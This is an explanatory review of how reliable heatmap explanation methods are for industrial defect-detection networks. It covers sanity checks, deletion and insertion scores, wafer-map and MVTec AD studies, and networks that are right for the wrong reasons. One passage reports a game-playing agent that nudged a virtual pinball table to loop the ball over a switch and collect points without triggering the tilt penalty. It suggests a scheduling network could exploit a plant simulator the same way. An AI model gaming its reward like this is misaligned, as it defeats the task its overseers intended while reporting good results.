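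Integrated Gradients and gradient times input fell in between. Their heatmaps still showed a recognisable bird from one of the test pictures after several stages of scrambling. Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two heatmaps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation stayed high when they ignored the signs of the attributions and dropped to about zero when they included them. Both methods multiply by the pixel's value, so the structure of the picture remains visible in the heatmap regardless of the weights.

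People can't tell by comparing heatmaps by eye whether one shows the evidence the network used. In *Interpretability of Deep Learning Models for Visual Defect Detection*, Elion, Tabti and Budynek compared four methods on photographs of castings and steel strip. They recommended Grad-CAM over occlusion for convolutional networks (which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture), partly because it was faster and its highlights looked tighter in some examples. They left a quantitative comparison to future work. Tighter highlights are easier to read, but the study didn't show that they match what the network used more closely.

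A method that returned pure noise would do extremely well on the scrambling test, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. One common similarity score, SSIM, depends on whether the values in two heatmaps rise and fall together. Two sets of random numbers don't rise and fall together, so the score is near zero and the method appears to react strongly to the scrambling. Gradients in deep networks are rather noisy, which helps them pass the test.

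Scrambling the last layers also leaves much of the network unchanged. If the early layers don't respond to a patch of bare metal, no later layer can respond to it either, so a faithful heatmap should leave the patch blank both before and after the scrambling. Regions that produce large values in the early layers also tend to stay important. Binder and colleagues derive a formula showing that if one region's values are ten times those of another region of the same size, then with random weights the weaker region outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger one only about 3% of the time. Some networks also have shortcuts that carry values past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues scrambled a single layer in one such network, ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful heatmap should also change little.

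The choice of task also matters. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes purpose-built tasks on which guided and plain backpropagation do equally well. But *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that every tested method that leaves gradients unmodified reacts to scrambling, which agrees with the original finding about Guided Backpropagation.

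Binder and colleagues, several of whom helped develop LRP, accept that scrambling a network's weights should change an explanation. They object to ranking methods by how much the explanation changes, and recommend using the test only to check whether it changes at all. Researchers still use the test; *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to a new network design.

Binder and colleagues also found that Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients in a different test, which blurs the highlighted regions of the picture and records how the score changes. The two results for Guided Backpropagation are compatible because a well-trained network often relies on the edges of an object, so a heatmap of edges can point to the right pixels without depending on the weights. Such a heatmap would presumably still highlight edges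 if the network had learned to use something else.

### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test starts from the full picture and removes pixels in the order of the heatmap, highest first, while recording the network's confidence in its original answer. If *f* is the fraction removed, the result is the area under the curve:

Deletion = ∫₀¹ P(c | x without its top fraction *f*) d*f*,

where P is the network's probability for the class *c* that it chose for picture *x*. A low value is good because it means that confidence fell early. Maess, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, call this pixel-flipping. The insertion test goes the other way, starting from an empty picture and adding the highest-ranked pixels first, so a high value is good.

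Suppose a picture of a housing is divided into five strips. The network's score for "defective" is 0.1, plus 0.6 if the strip with a scratch is visible and 0.2 if the strip with a reflection is visible. If a heatmap ranks the scratch first and the reflection second, the scores are 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 as the strips are removed in that order. The area under the line joining these scores, plotted against the fraction of strips removed, is 0.22. A heatmap that ranks the scratch fourth and the reflection fifth gets 0.70, and random orders average 0.50. In the insertion test, which starts with all strips hidden and reveals them in ranked order, the first heatmap gets 0.78 and the second 0.30.

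No ranking can achieve a deletion score below 0.22 here, because the network's output never falls below 0.1 and doesn't change until one strip is removed. The best possible deletion score therefore depends on the network. A score of 0.4 may be excellent for one network and no better than chance for another, so readers need the score of a random deletion order for comparison.

The test is harder to interpret when there are two scratches and either is enough for a score of 0.9. If the heatmap ranks both scratches at the top, its deletion score is 0.34. If it ranks one first and the other last, the score is 0.82, even though the strip it ranks first would alone justify the rejection. Both heatmaps get 0.82 in the insertion test. The deletion test therefore favors the heatmap that ranks all the evidence highly, but the insertion test doesn't distinguish it from one that ranks only enough evidence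 for a rejection highly.

As with occlusion, the network may react to how unusual the altered image looks. One remedy, called remove-and-retrain, is to remove the highlighted pixels from the training images and train new networks on what remains. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) uses this procedure. A steep fall in accuracy shows that the removed pixels carried information about the class. But the network at the inspection station is a different one and may have relied on something else.

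### Grad-CAM on wafer maps

Jia and colleagues, in a preprint from May 2026, applied both tests to WM-811K, a public collection of 811,457 wafer maps. People have assigned 172,950 of them to nine classes, such as "scratch", "edge ring" and "none". They trained four network designs three times each, from different random starting points, and kept wafers from the same production lot together when splitting the data so that near-duplicates couldn't inflate the results. They explained each trained network's decisions on 198 maps, 22 per class, which gives 594 decisions per design. They removed pixels by setting them to zero, the value for the background outside the wafer.

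The first three columns of numbers in the table cover all three trained networks of each design. The last three come from one trained network and 198 maps. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for the nine classes.

| Network and method | Balanced accuracy | Rank correlation with failed chips | Deletion, zeros | Random order, zeros | RISE, zeros | Deletion, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
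| ResNet18+CBAM, Grad-CAM | 90% | 0.037 | 0.495 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 90% | 0.015 | 0.525 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 82% | 0.042 | 0.432 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 80% | 0.318 | 0.211 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |

The two convolutional networks, ResNet18+CBAM and DenseNet121, classify the wafers best, but their Grad-CAM heatmaps have almost no relation to where the failed chips are. In Jia and colleagues' examples, the ResNet heatmap has nearly the same blob in the upper left corner for all nine classes, and DenseNet's blob tends to be in a lower corner. When the heatmaps are laid over the wafers, most of the apparent variation between classes comes from the wafer showing through.

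As with the weld seams, heatmaps that miss the defects don't show whether the network or the explanation method is at fault, but here the deletion scores help to decide. For both convolutional networks, removing pixels in the order given by Grad-CAM lowered confidence about as quickly as removing them at random. With the ResNet, setting the top 10% of pixels (410 of 4,096) to zero lowered confidence by only 0.046, compared with 0.492 for ViT-Tiny and its Rollout heatmaps. Yet RISE found an order for the same ResNet that made confidence collapse almost at once. Grad-CAM had therefore missed pixels that the network depended on, at least when they were replaced with zeros. In one example with failures clustered at the centre of the wafer, Grad-CAM highlighted the lower left corner for DenseNet, while an occlusion map of the same network highlighted the centre.

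Grad-CAM's coarse grid may be part of the reason, but probably not all of it. Grad-CAM also did no better than chance on ViT-Tiny (0.492), which has a 16 by 16 grid, though it was not designed for that kind of network. Jia and colleagues propose that a method does better the more directly it reads the quantities that carry information to the network's output. To check this, they used only the attention weights from ViT-Tiny's last layer, which gave 0.367, between Grad-CAM and full Rollout. They also considered whether ViT-Tiny scores well only because it is a weaker classifier with simpler behavior. On 140 maps that all four networks classified correctly, ViT-Tiny still scored 0.216, while the convolutional networks scored about 0.50 to 0.55.

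Scores vary widely around these averages. Within each design the standard deviation across wafer maps is between 0.23 and 0.29, so even a method with a good average will produce some poor heatmaps, which matters because an inspector looks at one at a time. Wafers without a defect pattern are the hardest to explain, with deletion scores from 0.593 for ViT-Tiny to 0.873 for DenseNet. This is presumably because removing chips from a clean wafer rarely creates a pattern, so "none" remains the most likely answer whatever order the chips are removed in. The deletion test is therefore of little use for finding out why a network passed a part.

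### Zeros or blur

Whether Rollout or Grad-CAM scores better depends on how the removed pixels are filled, so the table doesn't establish that Rollout is the better method. When Jia and colleagues used a blurred copy of the picture instead of zeros (last column), both convolutional networks with Grad-CAM scored better than ViT-Tiny with Rollout. ViT-Tiny's score rose from 0.221 to 0.693 on the same 198 maps.

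A likely reason is that the two fills remove different things. If a heatmap marks a small block in the middle of a large cluster of failed chips, filling the block with zeros leaves a hole in the cluster. Blurring replaces the block with an average of its surroundings, which are also failed chips, so the cluster looks much as it did before. Blurring therefore puts a sparse, accurate heatmap at a disadvantage.

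Zeros seem the better fill for wafer maps, since they stand for "no chip here". But they aren't neutral, because a wafer with holes in its interior doesn't occur in production. Jia and colleagues report random-order scores only for zeros, so it is unknown whether any of the blur scores beats chance. They conclude that faithfulness in such tests is a property of the combination of network, explanation method and fill, and they don't rank the methods in general.

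RISE may have an unfair advantage in this comparison because its masks set parts of the picture to zero, almost exactly as the deletion test does. The deletion and insertion tests that Jia and colleagues use also come from the same paper as RISE. Some of RISE's lead on the wafer maps could therefore reflect how the network reacts to zeros rather than how it classifies an unaltered wafer. Scoring the RISE heatmaps with blur instead of zeros could test this, but the blur experiment covered only Grad-CAM and Rollout. RISE's insertion scores, between 0.818 and 0.858, are some evidence that the pixels it highlights do matter, because the networks recognised the class from a small part of the wafer.

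### The test on photographs of products

Jia and colleagues found on MVTec AD that the shared use of zeros doesn't guarantee RISE a good score. They pooled all product categories and trained the same four designs to separate good from defective items, this time starting from networks already trained on everyday photographs. They then explained the decisions of one trained network per design on 200 defective images. "Overlap" in the table is the area shared by the highlighted region and the marked defect, divided by the area covered by either.

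| Network | Deletion, own method | Deletion, RISE | Insertion, own method | Insertion, RISE | Overlap with defect, own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18+CBAM | 0.413 | 0.886 | 0.846 | 0.905 | 0.133 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.909 | 0.927 | 0.102 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.671 | 0.938 | 0.944 | 0.937 | 0.141 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.770 | 0.656 | 0.855 | 0.792 | 0.244 |

RISE now does worse than Grad-CAM on all three networks that use Grad-CAM. A finer mask grid didn't help consistently. The transformer with Rollout had the best deletion score of the four pairings on the wafer maps. Here it has the worst, yet its heatmaps overlap most with the real defects. An inspector judging by eye would probably choose the heatmaps with the worst deletion score.

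Jia and colleagues take this as a case where attention covers the defect without ranking the pixels that the decision depends on. That may be right, but the DenseNet row suggests that the test itself may not work well on these photographs. With RISE, DenseNet's confidence in "defective" averages about 0.94 both as the most important pixels are removed and as they are added to an empty picture. The network apparently classifies nearly everything as defective, including pictures that are mostly blank. It may have learned to separate clean products from anything unusual, which would include pictures with blanked-out areas. This would also explain why RISE fails, because RISE depends on masks lowering the score more in some places than in others.

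The overlap figures have a weakness too, because they depend heavily on the size of the defects. Jia and colleagues counted the upper half of each heatmap's values as highlighted. When the highlighted area covers half the picture, a defect that fills 5% of the picture can reach an overlap of at most 0.10, even if all of it is highlighted.

### Stable heatmaps

Users want similar parts to get similar heatmaps. Jia and colleagues tested this on the wafer maps by rotating each one by up to 15 degrees, shifting it by up to three pixels or adding slight noise, then comparing the heatmaps before and after. A similarity score of 1 means the two heatmaps are identical up to a scale factor. DenseNet with Grad-CAM had a mean score of 0.891 and a median of about 0.99, but its heatmaps did no better than random order in the deletion test.

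A heatmap that ignores the input can easily achieve high stability. A blob that always sits in the same corner hardly changes when the wafer rotates, while a heatmap that follows the defect moves with it and scores lower. Maess and colleagues describe the extreme case, an explanation that spreads the output evenly over all pixels, which is as stable as possible but useless for every decision. They therefore look for a second property, that explanations of different outputs should differ. Rollout lacks this property by design because it doesn't distinguish between classes.

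### When methods disagree

Two explanation methods applied to the same network and image often highlight different regions, which researchers call the disagreement problem. In the wafer study, rollout, last-layer attention and Grad-CAM had deletion scores of about 0.21, 0.37 and 0.49 for the same transformer design, so they must have ranked the pixels differently.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, since they may use different baselines or answer different questions. Taking a vote among methods doesn't resolve the disagreement, because methods can share part of their calculation. For instance, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline and gradient times input both multiply by the pixel's value, so when those two agree, the second adds little evidence.

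Nobody knows the right heatmap for a real inspection network, so Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, used artificial data with known logical rules. An AND rule is true only if all its inputs are true, an OR rule if at least one is, and their XOR rule if exactly one is. They added inputs that had no influence on the answer, trained small networks on 21 such datasets, and checked whether any input needed for the answer received a lower heatmap score than an irrelevant one. About three quarters of the networks solved their task perfectly, and the main analysis uses only those.

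Their earlier work on these rules found that none of the methods they examined captured all the necessary information in every situation. The new study covers 14 methods, many of which had more trouble when the answer needed several inputs together than when one of several was enough. A factory example of needing several inputs together would be a rule that rejects a casting only if a pore lies close to a sealing surface. The pore and its position both matter, so a heatmap that shows only the pore is an incomplete explanation.

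When any one of several inputs is enough for a decision, more than one heatmap is correct. For the housing with two scratches, a heatmap could mark one scratch as the smallest sufficient reason or both scratches as all the available reasons. Unless readers know which of these the method shows, they can't tell whether a blank area had no influence or just wasn't needed in addition to the marked one.

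Many methods also gave the irrelevant inputs scores above zero, so a positive score doesn't reliably indicate influence. It is unclear whether a score of 8 means twice the influence of a 4, or whether a 5 on one part is comparable with a 5 on another. Integrated Gradients identified the needed inputs best when Schwenke and Atzmueller dropped the signs of negative scores, while KernelSHAP did best when they set those scores to zero.

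They urge some caution about their results. They could not explain why random forests, a simpler kind of model trained for comparison, also gave the irrelevant inputs noticeable importance on the smaller datasets. The networks may have picked up the same irregularity, in which case some of the explanations that looked wrong would be correct. The networks also had only a few inputs and two layers, so they were far smaller than an inspection system with 150,000 inputs. Still, if a method misses part of an AND rule in a tiny network, there is little reason to trust it in a large one.

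### What a defensible heatmap report would contain

A report on a heatmap should specify the trained network, the output being explained, and the method with its settings, such as the Grad-CAM layer or the baseline, so that someone else can reproduce the heatmap. It should also give the deletion and insertion scores, the fill used, the score of a random order, and the result with at least one other fill. Jia and colleagues also recommend comparing the method with RISE, which is feasible on a sample of parts. If the ranking changes with the fill, the report should state this and explain which fill makes physical sense for the product.

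A report on heatmaps should give the result of a scrambling test as a pass or a fail. It should list overlap with marked defects under a separate heading, because overlap doesn't measure faithfulness. Any averages should include their spread and the number of separately trained networks they cover. The report should also give the number of blank heatmaps, since rescaling can make a nearly empty one look meaningful.

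For a single rejected part, an engineer can test the highlighted region directly. In the housing example, she could replace the bright streak with the same area from a photograph of a good housing in the same position. If the score falls from 0.91 to 0.35, below the threshold of 0.50, but stays near 0.90 when she replaces equally large areas elsewhere, she has direct evidence that the rejection depended on the streak's area. Each replacement takes one extra pass through the network, so a station could run several for every part it rejects.

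## Can explanations expose a network that is right for the wrong reason?

An engineer who replaces the bright streak on a housing with clean metal already suspects that the network relies on it. A network that relies on something nobody has thought of and still gives the right answers is harder to catch, because no complaint prompts anyone to investigate. Researchers have found several such networks with heatmaps, but it is less clear that heatmaps help someone who doesn't know what to look for.

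### Why the test set doesn't reveal it

In machine learning, the Clever Hans effect refers to correct outputs that rest on spurious features, which correlate with the right answer in the available data but have no lasting connection with it. The effect is named after Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that he had learned to read the subtle facial expressions of the people asking him questions, and couldn't answer when he didn't see a face.

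Suppose a factory collects 500 photographs of good housings from the line and 500 of scratched ones, which inspectors set aside and photographed later at a rework bench. The lamp at the bench leaves a reflection on the rim. The developers shuffle the pictures, train on 800 and test on 200. A network that responds only to the reflection gives the same answer on every picture as one that responds only to the scratch, so both score 100%. A larger test set from the same two places wouldn't distinguish the two networks, and neither would cross-validation, which only divides the same pictures differently. On the line, where no rim has the reflection, the network that responds to the reflection passes every scratched part.

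In real data, some scratches usually appear without the reflection, but a network that relies on the reflection can still have high average accuracy. If 10 of the 200 test pictures show a scratch without the reflection, and the network misses those 10 but classifies the rest correctly, its accuracy is 95%.

Pictures from another source could reveal the problem without any explanation method, if reflections and scratches don't go together in those pictures. But people who don't suspect the reflection have no particular reason to collect them. Explanations are attractive because they might reveal the problem using the pictures the factory already has.

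### Source tags on horse pictures

The best-known case comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019). The paper compared a deep network with a Fisher vector model, an older kind of image classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses with excellent accuracy. Heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) highlighted the horse and rider for the deep network, but for the Fisher vector model they highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming the photograph's source. Nobody had noticed these tags, because people rarely look through a whole dataset of that size.

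Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag weakened the Fisher vector model's decision considerably but left the deep network's almost unchanged. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model's answer changed from "car" to "horse". The edits are much stronger evidence than the heatmap, because they don't depend on LRP being faithful.

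In another of their cases, a network learned by trial and error in a simulation, as networks for production scheduling can. It played a pinball video game better than humans. Late in training, its heatmaps concentrated on a few high-scoring switches and not on the flippers. Replays of the games showed that the network nudged the virtual table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a switch indefinitely, without triggering the penalty for tilting. A real table would penalise such nudging after a few strong movements. A scheduling network could exploit a gap in a plant simulator in the same way and get excellent simulated results.

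Inspecting heatmaps one by one takes too long for large datasets, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps into groups. SpRAy computes an LRP heatmap for every picture of a class and shrinks them all to the same small size. It then links similar heatmaps and computes the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links. If the heatmaps fell into four completely separate groups, exactly four eigenvalues would be zero, so a jump after the fourth-smallest value suggests four groups. A person then looks at examples from each group and judges whether the network's strategy makes sense.

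SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector model's horse pictures: horse and rider, a tag in upright pictures, a tag in wide pictures, and wooden hurdles with other riding equipment. It also found a flaw in the deep network that people had missed when they inspected the heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The network accepts only square pictures, so the software padded the borders of the others. On aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly changed the network's output.

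Fraunhofer HHI's *Spectral Relevance Analysis* argues that investigators bring their own bias when they examine single heatmaps or test a network for chosen features. Grouping the heatmaps reduces this bias because the software finds unusual ones whether or not anyone suspected them. But the groups depend on where the highlights lie, so a tag that always appears in the same corner forms a tight group, while a reflection that can appear anywhere on a part may not form one. Someone also has to judge each group, which isn't always easy. The hurdles, for example, aren't part of the horse, but they do appear with horses outside the dataset too.

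### High-frequency noise in an anomaly detector

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found a spurious strategy in industrial inspection that pixel heatmaps mostly concealed. They examined a detector they call D2Neighbors, which compares a new photograph *x* pixel by pixel with the training photographs *u*ⱼ of good items. Its anomaly score is

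f(x) = softminⱼ ‖x − uⱼ‖²,

a smoothed version of the smallest squared distance. On five of the 15 MVTec AD product categories (bottle, capsule, pill, toothbrush and wood), this simple detector reached F1 scores above 0.9. F1 is the harmonic mean of two shares, the share of rejected items that are defective and the share of defective items that the detector rejects.

LRP divides the anomaly score among the good photographs, giving most of it to the nearest, and then divides each photograph's share among the pixels in proportion to their squared differences. The heatmaps mostly marked the defects. A smaller but noticeable part of the score came from irrelevant background pixels, and the heatmaps didn't show what the detector was responding to there.

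To find out, Kauffmann and colleagues added what researchers call a virtual layer. It converts the picture into frequencies and straight back into pixels, so the detector's output stays exactly the same, but LRP can now stop at the frequencies. A low frequency is a gradual change in brightness across the picture, and a high frequency is a rapid alternation between neighbouring pixels. If Δ is the difference between the new photograph and one good photograph, and v_k is the pattern for frequency *k*, then pixel *i* at frequency *k* contributes

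Δᵢ × (v_k)ᵢ × (v_k · Δ)

to the squared distance. Adding up a pixel's contributions over all frequencies gives Δᵢ², the pixel's share in the ordinary heatmap.

Two neighbouring pixels are enough to show how this works. Suppose they differ from the good photograph by 3 and 1, so their squared differences are 9 and 1. The same difference can be written as a smooth part (2, 2) plus an alternating part (1, −1), which gives these contributions:

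| | Smooth part | Alternating part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Second pixel | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Sum | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The ordinary heatmap corresponds to the last column. In the bottom row, a fifth of the distance comes from the rapid alternation. When Kauffmann and colleagues did this for whole photographs, they found that the unexplained background contributions came mostly from high frequencies, that is, fine noise.

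Noise can contribute much of the score and still be nearly invisible in a heatmap. For example, a defect of 100 pixels with a squared difference of 0.5 each adds 50 to the score, as does a background of 50,000 pixels with a squared difference of 0.001 each. But each defect pixel is 500 times stronger than a background pixel, so an inspector sees a bright defect on a blank background.

### When the picture improves

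Kauffmann and colleagues tested how the reliance on noise would affect the network in use by changing how the software shrinks the photographs to 224 by 224 pixels. The original method, nearest-neighbour resizing, copies a single pixel of the large photograph, including its noise, for each pixel of the small one. They replaced it with a method that uses antialiasing, which smooths the transitions between neighbouring pixels and so removes much of the noise. An engineer might well make this technical improvement without consulting anyone.

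D2Neighbors' false negative rate, the share of defective parts it misses, rose from 4% to 26%, and its F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.80. Judging roughly from these averages, the share of rejected parts that were actually defective hardly changed, so nearly all of the drop in F1 came from missed defects.

The made-up defect above shows how cleaner pictures can lead to missed defects. With noise, the defective part scores 100 and a good part scores 50, so a threshold of 80 separates them. Suppose half of the noise comes from the new photograph and half from the stored one. Antialiasing the new photograph then lowers both scores by 25, so the defective part scores 75 and passes. No alarm signals the change, and the new pictures look better than the old ones. BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a summary from the institute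 where most of the researchers work, adds that more noise can also make a detector malfunction.

The table gives F1 scores averaged over the five categories. "Blur" means that Kauffmann and colleagues inserted a layer that blurs the picture before the detector processes it.

| Detector | Original resizing | Antialiased resizing |
|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| D2Neighbors with blur | 0.94 | 0.93 |
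| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| PatchCore with blur | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| D2Neighbors, absolute differences | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| D2Neighbors, fourth powers | 0.91 | 0.83 |

The last two rows fit the explanation. Squaring gives large differences extra weight, and fourth powers give them even more, while absolute differences count each difference in proportion to its size. In the made-up example, the background would account for about 96% of the distance with absolute differences and almost none with fourth powers. The real detector still lost 0.08 with fourth powers, so the example exaggerates how much they protect it.

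D2Neighbors compares pixels directly and is not a deep network, so a factory could learn that noise affects its results without looking inside it. The PatchCore result matters more here because PatchCore compares values from the middle layers of a pre-trained network. Its performance fell by 0.07 and recovered with the blur. However, the frequency explanations are of D2Neighbors, and the evidence against PatchCore is mainly this change in performance.

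The change in deployment was also simulated, by replacing one resizing routine with another on the same MVTec AD photographs. Kauffmann and colleagues analysed only the five categories on which D2Neighbors did well, so the size of the drop may not carry over to other products. Blurring is not a general remedy either, because a hairline crack is itself a high-frequency pattern and could disappear along with the noise.

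It is also debatable whether this is the Clever Hans effect in the original sense. The source tag was a sign of a horse, whereas noise raises the score of good and defective parts alike, and the threshold happens to suit the total. Kauffmann and colleagues trace the problem less to the data than to the design of the detector, which cannot filter out noise. An engineer who noticed the shift could lower the threshold (to 50 in the example) instead of adding blur. Kauffmann and colleagues consider such adjustments possible but prefer to correct the detector, because otherwise each system built on it needs its own adjustment, and another after the next change.

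The figures above come from the 2024 preprint. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*. Its abstract also reports significant performance losses under "plausible dataset shifts".

Kauffmann and colleagues also examined pre-trained networks that developers reuse for many tasks, including CLIP, which learned from pictures and their captions on the internet. They used a version of LRP that assigns the similarity CLIP finds between two photographs to pairs of regions, one in each photograph. For two photographs of garbage trucks, much of the similarity came from a text logo in the corner. When they inserted a logo into every picture, the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Removing the parts of an early layer that responded most to text brought it back to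 85.0%. With two other pre-trained networks, the logos lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points. An inspection system built on a pre-trained network may therefore be misled by printed text, such as serial numbers or labels, even if the factory's own pictures wouldn't have taught it to rely on text.

### Did the network use the faulty connectors?

Arrighi, Barbon Junior and Pellegrino (2023), in *Explainable Automated Anomaly Recognition in Failure Analysis*, examined this question using a network that sorts pictures of printed circuit boards into faulty and sound. The training data recorded only whether a board was faulty, not where the fault was. Heatmaps from methods of the Grad-CAM family did not line up well with the faulty connectors.

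As with the weld seams and wafer maps, either the network or the heatmaps could have been at fault. Arrighi and colleagues checked both. The heatmaps often failed to capture the features that mattered to the network's decisions, so they were poor evidence for or against the network. When the researchers masked the faulty connectors in the original pictures, the predictions didn't change significantly. They conclude that the network may not have learned to base its decisions on features of the actual failures.

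The caution is justified, because the network may still classify a board as faulty if the mask itself is abnormal or if the fault left a trace elsewhere on the board. Pasting a sound connector over the faulty one would deal with the first possibility. Even so, the masking is more informative than the heatmaps. It shows that the network could reach much the same answers without the connectors, although it doesn't identify what the network used instead.

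### Features that nobody suspects

In the horse study, the researchers had the tagged pictures and could recognise a tag as irrelevant once they saw it highlighted. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when people lack this advantage. They planted a spurious feature in the training pictures so that they knew what the network had learned. For networks that estimate a child's age group from a hand X-ray, one feature was a hospital tag on every picture of the pre-puberty group. The others were a striped pattern and a blurred background. They repeated the experiments with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

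To check that a network relied on the tag, the researchers added it to pictures that the network had not assigned to the pre-puberty group and counted how often the network switched its answer to that group. They classified networks that switched in more than 85% of cases as spurious, and those that switched in less than 10% of cases for every planted feature as sound.

They then compared heatmaps using a similarity score on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The table gives their results for the tag on hand X-rays. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the picture. The "ideal" heatmap marks only the tag.

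| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network, tag present, against the ideal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network, tag present, against the ideal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious against sound network, tag absent | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

Heatmaps highlight a visible tag when the network uses it (first row), but they also highlight it, only somewhat less, when the network ignores it (second row). An engineer who sees a label highlighted on a part therefore can't conclude that the network relies on the label. Guided Backpropagation does best in the first row and has the most false alarms in the second. Both results fit its behaviour in the scrambling test, where it worked much like an edge detector, because a printed tag has sharp edges whether or not the network uses them.

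The third row covers the case where the engineer has only pictures without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps then fail to reveal the problem. This is clear for Guided Backpropagation, because the two networks' heatmaps look much alike. The low values for the other methods are harder to interpret, because two sound networks might differ just as much. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations from spurious and sound networks in this setting, using a measure meant to be comparable across all types of explanation. Its result is more hopeful. According to its subtitle, some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious features. A difference between two networks' heatmaps would still be of limited use in a factory, which has one network and no sound copy to compare it with.

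All the heatmap methods had trouble with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for. A second type of explanation measures how strongly a network responds to a concept that the user defines with example pictures. When Adebayo and colleagues tested for the tag and the stripes, this type detected both with fewer false alarms than heatmaps, but it also had trouble with the blur. A third type lists the training pictures that most influenced an answer. To use it, the researchers again had to know the spurious feature and choose pictures that contained it.

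They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some received a warning about possible spurious features. Among those who didn't, the median answer for a network that relied on such features was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds, so explanations made people more hesitant but didn't lead them to reject the network. Those who saw influential training pictures also gave sound networks a 3, which suggests that they doubted the networks in general rather than detected the spurious one. Among those who had been warned, only the group with concept explanations rejected the spurious network, with a median of 2, while the group with heatmaps stayed at 3.

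These were medical and dog pictures with planted features, and the participants were not inspectors judging parts they handle every day. A process engineer might recognise a fixture edge or a lamp reflection as irrelevant faster than a layperson recognises a suspicious stripe. But an engineer can also think of a harmless reason for almost any highlight near a part, and the false alarms in the second row of the table would affect engineers and laypeople alike.

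### Suppressing harmless differences in PatchCore

A newer approach automates the search for suspicious features. In *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability*, De Santis, Leo and Brambilla (2026) added a small network to PatchCore and trained it to break down the difference between a patch and the nearest stored normal one into at most four of 64 recurring patterns. For each pattern, a language model that can process images then received examples where the pattern was strong and similar-looking examples where it was absent. The model described the pattern and labelled it as an anomaly, a distractor (such as ordinary variation in appearance) or uncertain.

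De Santis and colleagues removed the distractors from the differences, amplified the anomalies and computed new scores. Unlike a heatmap study, this tests the labels, because removing a pattern that really indicates defects should make detection worse. Over 40 product categories, PatchCore's average AUROC rose from 0.872 to 0.886, and from 0.807 to 0.821 when the images were artificially corrupted. Removing and amplifying patterns at random lowered the AUROC.

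The descriptions account for only part of these gains. A version that chose the patterns using the small calibration set of good and defective pictures, without the language model's labels, achieved about two thirds of the gain on unaltered pictures and most of it on corrupted ones. Both versions need defective examples, which PatchCore otherwise does not require, but a median of 20 calibration pictures per category was enough.

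De Santis and colleagues also used three categories from RobustAD, a collection with real changes in lighting, position and background. PatchCore's AUROC fell from 0.875 on pictures like those it was built on to 0.607 under the changed conditions, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. The labels raised AUROC under the changed conditions to 0.660, recovering about a fifth of the loss. Either most of the harmful variation had not been labelled as a distractor, or it did not appear in the calibration pictures at all. The result also suggests caution about the resizing experiment, since RobustAD's creators found that artificial corruptions don't fully predict how a detector performs under real changes at the camera.

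### What discovery depends on

An explanation can expose a spurious feature only if the feature is visible in the form in which the explanation presents the input. Pixel-based explanations could show the source tag but not noise spread over the whole picture. Adebayo and colleagues' background blur is similar to the noise, because blurring removes high frequencies and adds no object that a heatmap could mark. A frequency-based explanation would be an obvious method to try, but their experiments didn't include one.

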